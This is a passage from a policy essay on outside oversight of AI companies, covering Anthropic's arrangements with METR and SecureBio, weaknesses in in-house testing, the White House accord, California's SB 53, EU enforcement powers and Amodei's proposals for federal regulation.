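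Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. With new evaluators, it kept the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made major cuts. The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, but the same facts about how a company trains a model may be both valuable to a rival and essential to judging whether the model is dangerous.

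A week later Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the evidence on the public's behalf. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customers' data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what was removed.

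Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and those at the lowest level need its approval before they publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is at this level while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore block the review, which is relevant to anyone judging its findings. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. This is sensible if the two organisations are still learning to work together, but it also rewards an evaluator for getting on well with the company.

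*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by Zvi, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, describes the original commitment as excellent, but he thinks practice has fallen somewhat short of it. He is right that METR can't see everything an employee might. But most employees can't see everything either, and the ban on vetoes is probably worth more than access to customers' data. The more serious weakness is that Anthropic chose METR and presumably could end the arrangement. One condition for a safety exception was a judge whom the actor can't appoint, overrule or dismiss, and METR meets only the part about overruling.

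Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still happens in-house. Even the best outside evaluator therefore sees only part of the work. The tests themselves may also be inadequate. In November Anthropic published research arguing that tests based on a single question may not show how a model behaves over a long conversation. An outside auditor who repeats a company's tests will miss the same problems.

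Governments have so far added little that they could enforce quickly. In late September, leaders of the main AI companies, including all four in the table, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord contains four measures, including a promise to use independent evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting out their own minimum conditions, including protection for evaluators against retaliation.

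California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. Zvi doubts that such requirements have much effect on a company that wants to get around them, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy this law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose AI models, carry out its own evaluations and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Companies can't choose the Commission or send it away, as they can with METR, but the Commission doesn't yet have a record to be judged by.

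In his November essay, Amodei asked American legislators for something similar. According to La Nación, he proposed that government agencies or licensed auditors be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and that regulators be able to stop companies from training models too capable for their safeguards. He wants a federal law to set a minimum, and Lotz quotes him as saying that states should be "free to go further in most areas".

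If this became law, it would bind Anthropic in a way the company couldn't undo by revising a policy. Samin, who accused the company of praising regulation in public while trying to weaken the bills themselves, would have reason to be cautious. Anthropic has answered that it wanted narrow, well-drafted rules, and objecting to one clause isn't the same as opposing regulation. The disagreement will be easier to settle when Congress has a specific text. If a committee proposes letting regulators block a model that Anthropic is ready to sell, the company's lobbyists will have to say whether they support that clause, and other people will be able to read what they asked for.
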